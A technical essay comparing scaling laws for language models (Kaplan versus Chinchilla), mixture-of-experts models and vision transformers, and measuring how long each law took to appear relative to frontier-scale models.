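Kaplan and his nine co-authors on the scaling study are all among the 31 people who wrote the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, published on 28 May 2020. The paper cites the scaling study as the reason for training much larger models on far fewer tokens than was usual. It also tests the study's forecast by plotting loss against compute for eight OpenAI models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The power law held for roughly another hundredfold increase in compute, with only small deviations.

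OpenAI seems to have followed the direction of the allocation rule but not its exact numbers. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, or about 1.7 tokens per parameter. Under Gundlach and colleagues' conversion of the rule into FLOP, the best use of GPT-3's compute budget was a model with about 510 billion parameters trained on only 100 billion tokens. Applying the Kaplan team's correction for batch size reduces the model to about 310 billion parameters, still much bigger than GPT-3. Kaplan's team noted that hardware limits often push researchers toward smaller models and longer training, which may explain OpenAI's choice.

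Other developers then copied the recipe. Hoffmann and colleagues list four more large language models from the next two years, with 137 to 530 billion parameters. Three of them trained on 270 to 300 billion tokens, about as many as GPT-3, and the fourth trained on fewer.

### The correction

Kaplan and colleagues warned that their compute and data laws would eventually contradict each other. Under the allocation rule, data grows so slowly that the compute law comes to predict a lower loss than the data law allows. They put the crossing at around 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, or 9 × 10²³ FLOP, and said it could be ten times higher or lower. GPT-3's training compute was already within that range.

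In March 2022, 57 months after the Transformer's debut, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a different rule. They estimated the best model size in three ways: by taking the lowest loss reached at each level of compute across many training runs, by using the isoFLOP method, and by fitting a single equation to all the results. The exponents relating model size to compute were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with Kaplan's 0.73. With an exponent of one half, model size and data should grow equally fast, and the two rules soon diverge as compute increases.

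| Increase in compute | Kaplan: model | Kaplan: data | Hoffmann: model | Hoffmann: data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 29 times | 3.5 times | 10 times | 10 times |
| 1,000 times | 155 times | 6.5 times | 32 times | 32 times |

For a compute budget of 10²² FLOP, Kaplan's rule, again in the converted form, gives a model of about 41 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens. Hoffmann's gives about 9 billion parameters and 185 billion tokens. For a budget the size of GPT-3's, Hoffmann's rule gives around 50 billion parameters and just over a trillion tokens.

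DeepMind tested this against Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters that it had recently trained on 300 billion tokens. It spent the same compute training Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects, the same in two and worse in four. It also needed far less compute to run, because it was a quarter of the size.

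That is strong evidence that Gopher was too big for its compute budget. It's weaker evidence for the exact exponent, because the team had only these two large runs and none at intermediate scales. They also saw signs that the best model size falls below a power law at high compute, so even their rule may recommend models that are too large.

The result has held up fairly well. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt from Epoch AI, reconstructed part of the data and refitted the single equation. The refit raised the exponent from 0.46, the outlier among the three estimates, to 0.51, which is closer to the other two.

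Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at about 10²² FLOP, switching from strict use of Kaplan's rule to Hoffmann's would give the same performance with slightly more than a quarter of the compute. They add that nobody knows which recipe many developers were using, so this is not an estimate of how much compute the industry wasted.

### What went wrong

Hoffmann's team blamed the learning-rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate during a run, and a model does best when the rate reaches its minimum just as the data run out. Kaplan's team used the same long schedule, about 130 billion tokens, for nearly every model, and used the loss at intermediate points to estimate what shorter training would have achieved. The learning rate was still high at those points, so the losses were worse than those of a short run with a schedule to match. That made training on less data look less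 effective than it was, which, in Hoffmann's account, helped raise the exponent for model size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives a version of this explanation.

But the schedule is probably not the main cause. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, trained five tiny models under several schedules, and the exponent hardly changed. Switching from Kaplan's single schedule per model to Hoffmann's several raised it from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas it should have fallen if the schedule were the main cause.

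They point instead to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. A language model stores a list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary, called an embedding. Kaplan's team left the embeddings out of the count because the curves looked cleaner without them. In a large model this makes almost no difference, but many of their models were small, and there the embeddings dominate. Pearce and Song's formula for the relation between the two counts is

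total parameters = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N is the count without embeddings. This is what it gives for three sizes:

| Parameters without embeddings | Total parameters | Share in embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.3 million | 96% |
| 10 million | 20 million | 51% |
| 1 billion | 1.05 billion | 5% |

From the top row to the middle one, the model grows by a factor of 100 in Kaplan's count but only about 9 in total parameters. Leaving out the embeddings therefore makes the best model size seem to grow much faster than it does. It also changes the compute count, which depends on the number of parameters, but not by enough to cancel this effect.

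To check that this was large enough to explain the discrepancy, Pearce and Song assumed Hoffmann's equation was correct, simulated 20 models across Kaplan's range of sizes and counted parameters Kaplan's way. The exponent was 0.74 or 0.78, depending on whether they used Hoffmann's original constants or Epoch AI's refit. In the five real models they trained, the exponent was 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings. Those models were very small, with at most 4.6 million parameters, but the agreement with both published exponents is unlikely to be chance.

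Another likely contributor is the warm-up, a period at the start of training when the learning rate climbs from zero. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later papers also cite Kaplan's use of the same warm-up at every scale. It lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens. At Hoffmann's ratio of roughly 20 tokens per parameter, a model with fewer than about 80 million parameters should have finished training by then, and many of Kaplan's models were that small.

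The training data are a less likely explanation. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the isoFLOP analysis, they got exponents of 0.50 on a different collection of web text and 0.53 on code.

These findings didn't require a frontier-scale budget. Pearce and Song published their tiny experiments in June 2024, more than four years after the original law. The lag between a law and the explanation of its errors can be longer than the lag between the paradigm's debut and the law.

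### The gap

With frontier lags of 28 and 35 months, the gaps are as follows, in months.

| Study | Grade | Publication lag | Gap, top-ten rule (T5-11B) | Gap, stricter reading (GPT-3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenfeld and colleagues | Fitted law | 27 | −1 | −8 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Allocation law | 31 | +3 | −4 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Corrected allocation law | 57 | +29 | +22 |

Under the top-ten rule, the fitted law and the frontier model arrived at almost the same time. The one-month gap means little because the frontier date is uncertain by several months, and counting Megatron-LM would change the gap to +1. The GPT-3 column is more reliable because both early laws were public before GPT-3, and no plausible error in the dates would change that.

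In early 2020, an outsider could have used Kaplan's compute law to make a good rough prediction of how the loss would fall at GPT-3's scale. But they would have got bad advice about how to allocate a large compute budget, and better advice wasn't available until 2022.

Kaplan and colleagues note in a footnote that Rosenfeld's study appeared after their own work was complete. If so, OpenAI had its scaling law by about September 2019, roughly four months before publishing it and eight months before announcing GPT-3.

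## Mixture-of-experts: five years to a first law that later work revised

Kaplan and colleagues could describe the size of an ordinary transformer with one number, because a model with more parameters also does more arithmetic on every token. A mixture-of-experts model can have more parameters without doing more arithmetic per token, so its scaling laws need at least two measures of size. The first such law came out in February 2022, five years after the technique's debut. It predicted that the technique would stop helping once models grew large enough, but a study published two years later reached the opposite conclusion.

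### How routing works

In a modern mixture-of-experts transformer, the experts are usually alternative versions of the feed-forward layer, the part of the network that processes each token separately and holds most of the parameters. A small extra network, the router, decides which experts handle which token. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, described the design that most later models build on:

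1. The router multiplies the numbers that represent a token by a matrix of trained weights, which gives a score for each expert.
2. It adds some random noise and keeps only the k highest scores.
3. It turns those scores into weights that add up to one.
4. The k chosen experts process the token, and the layer outputs the weighted sum of their results.

The other experts have a weight of zero, so the computer skips them. Without correction, a router tends to keep choosing the same few experts, which then train faster and get chosen even more. To counter this, Shazeer's team added a term to the training loss that penalizes uneven use of the experts.

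A token's active parameters are the ones it passes through. Shazeer's results on a news-text benchmark show how few of a model's total parameters can be active for each token. The table gives perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

| Model | Parameters | Operations per word | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier LSTM | 151 million | 151 million | 34.7 |
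| Mixture-of-experts, low compute | 4.3 billion | 9 million | 34.1 |
| Mixture-of-experts, medium compute | 4.3 billion | 34 million | 31.3 |
| Mixture-of-experts, high compute | 4.4 billion | 143 million | 28.0 |

The three mixture-of-experts models are almost the same size, so a law based only on parameter count would predict nearly the same perplexity for all of them. A law based only on compute also fails. When the team held compute at about 8 million operations per word and raised the number of experts to 4,096, perplexity fell to 24% below that of ordinary models with the same compute.

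### The debut and the early plots

The idea of mixture-of-experts dates from 1991, when Robert Jacobs and colleagues used a gating network to combine several networks. Each expert was then a complete network, according to *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (Fedus, Dean and Zoph, 2022). The paradigm debuted in January 2017, when Shazeer's team placed experts inside a larger model and beat the best published results in translation and language modelling.

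That larger model was an LSTM, whereas developers later scaled up transformers with experts. Counting from GShard, a Google translation model of June 2020, would shorten every lag in this section by 41 months but would not change the gap between the first scaling law and frontier scale. January 2017 is the better starting date because routing is the new feature, and it works in much the same way in LSTMs and transformers.

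The debut paper also contains a trend plot of perplexity for models with 4 to 4,096 experts, so the publication lag for that grade is zero. According to Fedus and colleagues, research then went fairly quiet while the field concentrated on the ordinary transformer. It revived with GShard, which plotted translation quality for models of up to 600 billion parameters. In January 2021 Switch Transformers, another Google paper, plotted loss against the number of experts and showed the gains shrinking beyond 256. Fedus and Zoph, who both worked on Switch Transformers, and their co-author Dean describe the scaling of this period as heuristic.

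### The first fitted law

*Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (Clark, de las Casas et al., 2022) fitted the first scaling law, 61 months after the debut. The team, mostly at DeepMind, started with six ordinary transformers of 15 million to 1.3 billion parameters. For each of three routing methods, they trained versions of each transformer with 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 experts, making 168 models including the original six. Every other feed-forward layer in these versions had experts, and each token went to one expert per layer.

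The three routing methods differed substantially. The first used a learned router with an added step that spread tokens evenly among the experts. The second trained the router by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for helping the model predict the next token. The third involved no learning. It divided each token's vocabulary number by the number of experts and used the remainder to pick the expert.

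For any one base model, the loss followed a rough power law in the number of experts, but the exponent shrank as the base model grew. With the learned router, doubling the number of experts cut the loss by about 2.4% at 15 million parameters and by 1.3% at 1.3 billion. Two separate power laws can't describe this, so the team added a term that combines them:

log L = a log N + b log E + c log N log E + d

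N is the number of active parameters, E is the number of experts, and the logarithms are base 10. The final version replaces E with a quantity that levels off when E is very small or very large, because results there departed from the power law. The same form fitted all three methods, with different constants.

The combined term determines how routing behaves at scale. The exponent for experts is b + c log N, where b is negative and c positive, so it moves towards zero as N grows. Clark's team expressed this as an effective parameter count, the size of the ordinary model that would reach the same loss. Their constants for the learned router give these values for 64 experts:

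| Active parameters | Effective parameter count | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 460 million | 4.6 |
| 1 billion | 3.1 billion | 3.1 |
| 10 billion | 21 billion | 2.1 |
| 100 billion | 150 billion | 1.5 |
| 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 1.0 |

The bottom three rows extrapolate well beyond the models in the fit. The dense-equivalent parameter count also depends on the task. One model with 110 million active parameters and 32 experts matched a dense model with 370 million parameters on the team's own validation text, but only one with 284 million on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

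This is a fitted law, not an allocation law, because every model was trained on 130 billion tokens and the equation has no term for data.

### The predicted limit

Routing stops helping when b + c log N reaches zero, so the limit is N = 10^(−b/c). Because b and c are in the exponent, small errors in them change the limit greatly. Recalculating the limits from the constants Clark and colleagues published, which are rounded to three decimal places, shows this effect.

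| Routing method | b | c | Limit from rounded constants | Published limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned router | −0.108 | 0.009 | 1 trillion | 937 billion |
| Reinforcement learning | −0.126 | 0.012 | 32 billion | 85 billion |
| Fixed rule | −0.136 | 0.012 | 215 billion | 83 billion |

Rounding alone moves two of the three limits by a factor of more than 2.5. Clark's team noted that changing b by 0.01 could bring the limit for reinforcement learning down to 9 billion. They also used that method to train one larger model, with a base size of about 7 billion and 64 experts, and it still clearly outperformed an ordinary model of the same size. The experiments therefore support the finding that the benefit shrank across the sizes tested, but they give little evidence of where it would end.

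Training every model on a fixed 130 billion tokens is a bigger problem. The smallest base model got about 8,700 tokens per parameter and the largest got 100, while a model at the 937-billion-parameter limit would get 0.14. Less than two months later, Hoffmann and colleagues, a group that included Clark, recommended roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Because larger models had less data per parameter, the equation can't separate the effect of model size from the effect of having less data. Data shortages should hurt mixture-of-experts models more than dense ones, because each expert learns only from the tokens sent to it.

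An appendix to Clark's paper already contained some evidence of this. Training a 15-million-parameter model for four times as long reduced its loss by 0.05 without routing and by 0.07 with 512 experts. Clark's team expected the limits to rise with more data. In September 2022, Fedus and colleagues suggested redoing the analysis in light of Hoffmann's result.

### The revision of 2024

*Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski et al.) revised the first law in February 2024, 85 months after the paradigm's debut. It is based on over 100 experiments with models of 129 million to 3.7 billion total parameters, trained on 16 to 130 billion tokens.

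They also varied the size of the experts, which Clark's team had kept equal to the original feed-forward layer. A granularity of G means splitting each expert into G smaller ones and sending each token to G times as many. The active parameters stay the same, but the router has many more combinations to choose from. The fitted equations, with N as total parameters and D as training tokens, were:

mixture-of-experts: L = 0.47 + (18.1 + 2.1/G^0.58)/N^0.115 + 30.8/D^0.147

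ordinary transformer: L = 0.47 + 16.3/N^0.126 + 26.7/D^0.127

Krajewski and colleagues then searched for the best model size, data and granularity at each compute budget, including the compute used by the router. This seems to be the first allocation law for the paradigm. For 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, its optimum is about 7 billion active parameters, 138 billion tokens and a granularity of 32. They estimate that a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP matches an ordinary one trained with 20 times as much, and that the advantage exceeds 40 times above 10²⁵ FLOP. The benefit therefore grows with size, rather than fading as in Clark's law.

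They attribute the difference to the fixed training length. If models grow and the data don't, both kinds end up badly undertrained, and the ordinary model eventually performs better. This is plausible, but their own equations don't produce that reversal. For very large models the terms in N almost vanish, and with 130 billion tokens the data terms come to 0.72 for mixture-of-experts and 1.04 for the ordinary transformer, so the mixture-of-experts model would still be ahead.

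Better support came a year later from an overlapping group. In *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025) kept the experts at full size, varied their number and the amount of data, and still found that the savings grew with scale. Small experts therefore aren't needed to overturn Clark's conclusion, and matching the data to the model seems to be enough.

### The laws of 2025 and 2026

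Ludziejewski and colleagues trained more than 280 models and fitted one equation to ordinary and mixture-of-experts transformers together:

L = a × Ê^δ × N^(α + γ ln Ê) + b × Ê^ω × D^(β + ζ ln Ê) + c

N is again the number of active parameters, and Ê is Clark's levelled-off number of experts. Because Ê appears in both exponents, the benefit of routing can shrink as models grow on fixed data and increase as a fixed model gets more data. The team chose this form to allow both patterns, so the good fit shows that the earlier findings are compatible, but it is not an independent discovery of either.

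Their law also implies that mixture-of-experts is not always better. With 10²⁴ FLOP for training, the best choice is an ordinary transformer if the finished model must run on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and a model with 16 experts if it can run on eight such chips.

Researchers now mostly agree that mixture-of-experts models save more compute at larger scales, and that the best one for a given budget has fewer active parameters and more training data than the best ordinary model. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, fitted scaling laws to over 300 models. They found that the best compute per token grows as the budget to the power 0.51, compared with 0.54 for ordinary models. Their law predicted a more than sevenfold compute saving for one design at 10²² FLOP. In a test of that prediction, a model with 0.85 billion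 active parameters matched an ordinary one with 6.1 billion after both trained on a trillion tokens.

Studies disagree about how sparse a model should be, meaning how small a share of its parameters each token should use. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, found that at a fixed compute budget the loss kept falling as models became sparser, provided nothing limited their total size. With a cap on total size, an intermediate level of sparsity was best. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) likewise reports that sparser models had a lower loss at every budget.

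By contrast, Tencent's study, *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025), found that a model can be too sparse. The researchers ran 446 experiments and fitted a law with five inputs: data, total parameters, active parameters, the number of active experts, and the share of those experts that process every token. Loss was lowest with 43% of parameters active in a model with 20 billion in total, and with 20% active in one with a trillion. After allowing for cost, they recommend 5% to 9% active as the practical minimum.

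Part of this conflict comes from what each team held constant. Apple's researchers fixed the compute, so a sparser model could train on more tokens. Tencent's researchers fixed the total size and the data, so a sparser model did less computation. Developers have gone further than Tencent's advice. Zhao and colleagues note that two openly released models, Kimi K2 and gpt-oss-120b, activate 4% or less.

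Loss may also overstate how capable sparse models are. Abnar and colleagues found that, among models with equal loss, the sparser ones did worse on reading comprehension, possibly because they do less computation per token.

The best expert size is unsettled too. In Krajewski's law, the best granularity rises from 8 to 64 as budgets grow. Tian and colleagues found that it stays the same at every budget, at the equivalent of 16 to 24 by Krajewski's definition, and Zhao's team concluded that about seven active experts is best at any size. Estimates also differ on the best share of active experts that process every token. Zhao's team put it at up to 31%. *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026), which applies the architecture to language models that write by removing noise, gives 33% and cites another 2026 study in which the best share fell from 17% to 8%.

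Tuning may explain some of these disagreements. According to *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (2026), the best learning rate and batch size change with the share of active experts but hardly change with expert size. A team that uses the same settings at every level of sparsity could therefore mistake poor tuning for an effect of sparsity. Tian's team checked their settings only for models with about 5% to 11% of experts active.

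Wan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization*, object that each new input to a scaling law adds constants to fit faster than researchers add experiments. Hoffmann's team fitted five constants using over 400 models, or about 80 per constant, while Tencent's law has 12 constants and about 37 experiments per constant. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* adds that the constants change with expert size, so no single set fits every design.

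Theory hasn't settled the question either. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (Zoubeirou a Mayaki, 2026) derives the same scaling exponents as for ordinary networks when only active parameters are counted, plus a small penalty for routing. But these are worst-case bounds, and real models may do better.

These disputes may matter less for large models. Across more than 670 models, Wan and colleagues found that the range of nearly optimal designs widened as compute increased, but their largest budget was 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, far below the frontier. Although later work revised Clark's conclusion, *MobileMoE* (2026), a scaling study of models small enough for phones, still uses the formula from Clark's equation for levelling off the number of experts.

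### When mixture-of-experts models reached the frontier

Parameter count is a poor measure of scale for mixture-of-experts models. Shazeer's largest model had 137 billion parameters, more than any other at the time, but each input used only a tiny fraction of them.

The first well-documented mixture-of-experts model that may have reached the overall frontier is GLaM (Du, Huang and colleagues, December 2021). It had 1.2 trillion parameters and outperformed GPT-3 on average across 29 language tasks. Training it took a third of GPT-3's energy, but that doesn't mean it took a third of the compute, because energy use also depends on chip efficiency. GLaM needed about half as much compute per token as GPT-3 and trained on about twice as many tokens, roughly 600 billion, so its total compute was similar, at around 3 × 10²³ FLOP. That was probably enough to put it in the top ten models by training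 compute in late 2021.

Two later models are better known. Google described Gemini 1.5 Pro, announced in February 2024, as a mixture-of-experts model but didn't publish its training compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek published much more about DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. The model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is less than a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4, released 21 months earlier, so DeepSeek-V3 almost certainly missed the top ten by training compute. It belongs in the comparison only if "frontier" means the best systems rather than the largest training runs.

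| Model | Frontier lag (months) | Gap, Clark's fitted law (61 months) | Gap, Krajewski's allocation law (85 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLaM | 59 | +2 | +26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 85 | −24 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95 | −34 | −10 |

GLaM gives the most defensible date for the first frontier model under the top-ten rule. The fitted law came out at almost the same time, and the allocation law about two years later. The frontier date could be too late, because Switch Transformer may have been in the top ten in January 2021, with compute probably between T5-11B's and GPT-3's. The gap for the fitted law would then be +13 months.

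According to unconfirmed reports, GPT-4, released in March 2023, is a mixture-of-experts model, but OpenAI didn't describe the architecture in its technical report. If GPT-4 is one, the paradigm took 74 months to reach the scale of the largest models, getting there 13 months after Clark's law and 11 months before Krajewski's.

### Did the first law delay adoption?

Clark's law predicted that the benefits of mixture-of-experts models would fade, which could have discouraged developers from training large ones. The law did affect the research debate. Krajewski's team opened their paper by asking whether such models would remain attractive as budgets grew, and cited it as a reason for doubt.

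However, none of the studies discussed here identifies a developer who rejected the architecture because of the law. Clark's team wrote in their conclusion that they meant to encourage adoption. They recommended routing for any model with up to 1.3 billion parameters, the largest size in their main experiments, and expected their best method to keep helping beyond 900 billion. GLaM had fewer than 100 billion active parameters, so even a literal reading of the law favoured routing at that size, though only by a factor of about 1.5.

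Developers also had practical reasons to hesitate. Fedus and colleagues note that sparse models need extra communication between chips and that some performed poorly after fine-tuning (further training on a specific task), especially on tasks that need reasoning. A modest predicted benefit may have made developers less willing to accept these drawbacks, but showing that would take evidence of how companies made their decisions, such as internal documents or interviews.

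## Vision transformers: a law within eight months

Researchers fitted a scaling law to vision transformers in less than eight months, compared with five years for mixture-of-experts models. The law was public well before any vision transformer came near the overall frontier. A rule for choosing the model's size took almost two years more.

### Patches as tokens

Attention compares every token with every other token. If each pixel of a 224 × 224 picture were a token, every layer would have to make about 2.5 billion comparisons. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, avoided this by using much larger tokens:

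1. Cut the picture into squares of 16 × 16 pixels, which gives 14 rows of 14 patches, or 196 in all.
2. List the 768 colour values in each patch and multiply them by a matrix of trained weights. The result is a vector that does the job of a word's embedding.
3. Add a second trained vector that marks the patch's position.
4. Feed the patches, plus one extra token, into a standard transformer encoder. A small classifier reads the extra token's final state and picks a label for the picture.

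With 196 tokens there are only about 38,000 comparisons. Halving the width of the patches gives four times as many tokens, so ViT-B/16 took four times as much compute to train as ViT-B/32, although the two have almost the same number of parameters. (The letter in these names gives the model's size, here "Base", and the number gives the patch width in pixels.)

Convolutional networks, which dominated image recognition at the time, are built on the assumptions that neighbouring pixels are related and that an object looks much the same wherever it appears. A vision transformer has to learn nearly all of this from data. The team's vision transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size when trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures. They did better only when trained on much larger datasets, such as JFT-300M, Google's private collection of 303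 million labelled pictures.

### The debut

October 2020 counts as the debut of vision transformers because one then matched the best existing systems on a task people already cared about. A very similar earlier model by Cordonnier and colleagues used patches of 2 × 2 pixels, which limited it to small images.

| Model | Type | ImageNet accuracy | Training cost (TPUv3 core-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
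| ViT-H/14 | Vision transformer | 88.55% | 2,500 |
| ViT-L/16 | Vision transformer | 87.76% | 680 |
| BiT-L | Convolutional | 87.54% | 9,900 |
| Noisy Student | Convolutional | 88.4% | 12,300 |

A core-day is one core of Google's TPUv3 chip running for one day. These models differ in training method as well as architecture, so the team also ran a controlled comparison of seven convolutional networks, six vision transformers and five hybrids, all trained on JFT-300M. The vision transformers needed a quarter to half as much compute as the convolutional networks to reach the same accuracy.

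That comparison plots accuracy against compute for vision transformers from 5.5 × 10¹⁹ to 4.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, but does not fit an equation to the points. It counts as a trend plot with a publication lag of zero.

### Laws for a different kind of image model

In the same month, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) reported fitted laws for transformers that generate images. These models predict a picture's colour values one at a time, so a picture of 32 × 32 pixels becomes 3,072 tokens. The loss fell as a power law in compute (C), down to a floor, and the best model size grew roughly as C^0.7, much as Kaplan's group had found for text.

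These laws describe models that work differently from a vision transformer. The models don't use patches, and each token can draw only on the tokens before it, whereas a vision transformer processes the whole image at once. The loss is also different, because it measures how well the model predicts colours. Counting these laws would give the vision transformer both a fitted law and an allocation law in the month of its debut.

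Henighan and colleagues came closer when they fine-tuned their 32 × 32 models to classify ImageNet pictures and found that the error rate followed a power law in model size. Image classification is the right task, but the tokens were still single colour values.

### The first law for vision transformers

*Scaling Vision Transformers* (Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2021) seems to contain the first scaling law fitted to vision transformers. It appeared in June 2021, about seven and a half months after the debut. All four authors had worked on the debut paper, and they had Kaplan's study as a template. Hestness's group had fitted power laws to image classifiers in 2017, so the paper's claim to be the first study of scaling laws for telling images apart, rather than generating them, is too broad.

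The models had 5 million to 2 billion parameters and trained on 1 million to 3 billion images, using from less than one core-day to more than 10,000. The team then measured each model's error on ImageNet in two ways. They either froze the model and trained a simple classifier on top, with ten examples of each class, or fine-tuned the whole model. The best results at each level of compute followed this curve:

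E = a(C + d)^(−b) + c

E is the error rate and C is the compute. The constant a sets the height of the curve, and b sets how steeply the error falls. The other two constants make the curve level off at its ends.

As compute C grows, the error approaches c. Zhai and colleagues suggest that ImageNet itself has a performance ceiling. Faulty labels are a likely reason, because they would count even a perfect model's correct answers as errors. c differs from the floor in a language model's loss, which measures how unpredictable text is.

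A pure power law gives an infinite error at zero compute, but an error rate can't exceed 100%. Even a model with almost no training will sometimes be right if it guesses the most common class. Adding d to the compute keeps the predicted error finite.

The table shows the effect with constants chosen purely for convenience (a = 0.6, b = 0.3, c = 0.1, d = 0.5).

| Compute (core-days) | Error without c and d | Error with c and d |
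|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 239% | 83% |
| 1 | 60% | 63% |
| 100 | 15% | 25% |
| 10,000 | 4% | 14% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 11% |

The curve holds only if the model and the dataset are both large enough. With 30 million images, the ten-example error of ViT-L/16 did not fall below about 27%, however long the model trained. With larger datasets it fell to 19%. The much smaller ViT-Ti/16 did no better with 3 billion images than with 30 million.

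The team also avoided a weakness that Hoffmann's group would find in Kaplan's study nine months later. They kept the learning rate fairly high and lowered it to zero just before each measurement, for short runs as well as long ones. This let them test each model after several lengths of training without starting again each time.

The main dataset was private, so outsiders couldn't repeat the whole study, but the same equation fitted results on a public set of up to 13 million images. The fit was poor on one test, recognising pet breeds. Zhai and colleagues warned that their conclusions might not hold at larger scales.

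This is a fitted law and not an allocation law, because it implies that developers should enlarge the model as compute grows but has no formula for how much.

### The law for size and shape

That formula came in May 2023, 31 months after the debut, when Alabdulmohsin, Zhai and colleagues published *Getting ViT in Shape*. They worked out how to scale the network's depth (the number of layers), its width (the length of the vector for each patch) and the size of its feed-forward layers. Shape matters more for vision transformers than for predicting text, where Kaplan's group had found that it hardly matters. Reshaping ViT-B/14 and adjusting its training length raised its ten-example accuracy on ImageNet from 76.6% to 78.5%, with no extra compute.

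For each dimension x and compute budget t, they fitted an equation of this form:

error = A/x^p + (B × x^q + K)/t^r + floor

Increasing x reduces the first term, because a bigger network can learn more. It raises the second, because every training image then costs more and the budget covers fewer of them. The error is lowest where the two effects balance, which gives

best x ∝ t^(r/(p+q))

The exponents were about 0.6 for the feed-forward layers, 0.45 for depth and 0.22 for width. The recipe splits any increase in compute equally among the three, so a thousandfold increase counts as tenfold for each. The feed-forward layers become 4 times larger, and the network becomes 2.8 times deeper and 1.7 times wider. Estimating these exponents took 115 experiments, compared with more than 400 for Hoffmann's rule, which covers only the total number of parameters.

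In the first allocation law for vision transformers, the best parameter count grows about 2.5 times for every tenfold increase in compute. With 100 times more compute, the model should be about 6 times larger, compared with 25 times under the C^0.7 rule for pixel models. Some of that difference may come from method, since Henighan's group, like Kaplan's, did not count embedding parameters.

To test the recipe, the team designed a model for the compute budget of ViT-g/14, which has about a billion parameters and had trained on 16 billion examples. The result, SoViT-400m/14, has 428 million parameters and trained on 40 billion examples. After fine-tuning, it scored 90.3% on ImageNet, compared with 90.2% for the larger model, and needed less than half as much compute to run. It was weaker at dividing a picture into labelled regions, scoring 43.7 against 44.8. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues suggest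 that a different shape might suit that task better.

### Two dates for the frontier

If the frontier means the best image classifiers, vision transformers reached it at their debut, because ViT-H/14 matched or beat its rivals. It wasn't the largest, because both convolutional systems in the table above had used far more compute. The largest model in Zhai's study, ViT-G/14, had nearly 2 billion parameters, about twice as many as any earlier classifier the study lists. If the frontier means the largest models, vision transformers reached it in the same paper that reported their scaling law.

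For the overall frontier, the clearest candidate is ViT-22B, which Google announced in February 2023. Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, give enough detail for an estimate:

- Images: 65,000 per step × 177,000 steps ≈ 11.5 billion
- Tokens: 11.5 billion images × 256 patches ≈ 3 trillion
- Compute: 6 × 21.7 billion parameters × 3 trillion tokens ≈ 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP

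The approximation seems to work for vision transformers. For ViT-H/14 it gives 4.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, close to the 4.3 × 10²¹ that Dosovitskiy and colleagues reported.

The same calculation puts ViT-22B among the large language models of its day.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM (Google) | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | 530 billion | 270 billion | 8.6 × 10²³ |
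| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| ViT-22B (Google) | 22 billion | 3 trillion | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| BLOOM (BigScience) | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ |

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and several further-trained versions of PaLM probably also ranked above ViT-22B. ViT-22B was therefore near tenth place and may have just missed the top ten. Epoch AI later described it as the only non-generative vision model near the frontier of compute, so if it missed, no vision transformer had reached the top ten on its own by then.

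There is also a small chance that the overall date should be much earlier, because ViT-G/14 used about 6 × 10²² FLOP, a fifth of GPT-3's compute, which may have been close to the top-ten threshold in June 2021.

With ViT-22B as the overall frontier model, the frontier lag is 28 months and the gaps are as follows, in months.

| Study | Grade | Publication lag | Gap, field frontier (best models) | Gap, overall frontier |
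|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dosovitskiy and colleagues | Trend plot | 0 | 0 | −28 |
| Zhai and colleagues | Fitted law | 8 | +8 | −20 |
| Alabdulmohsin and colleagues | Allocation law | 31 | +31 | +3 |

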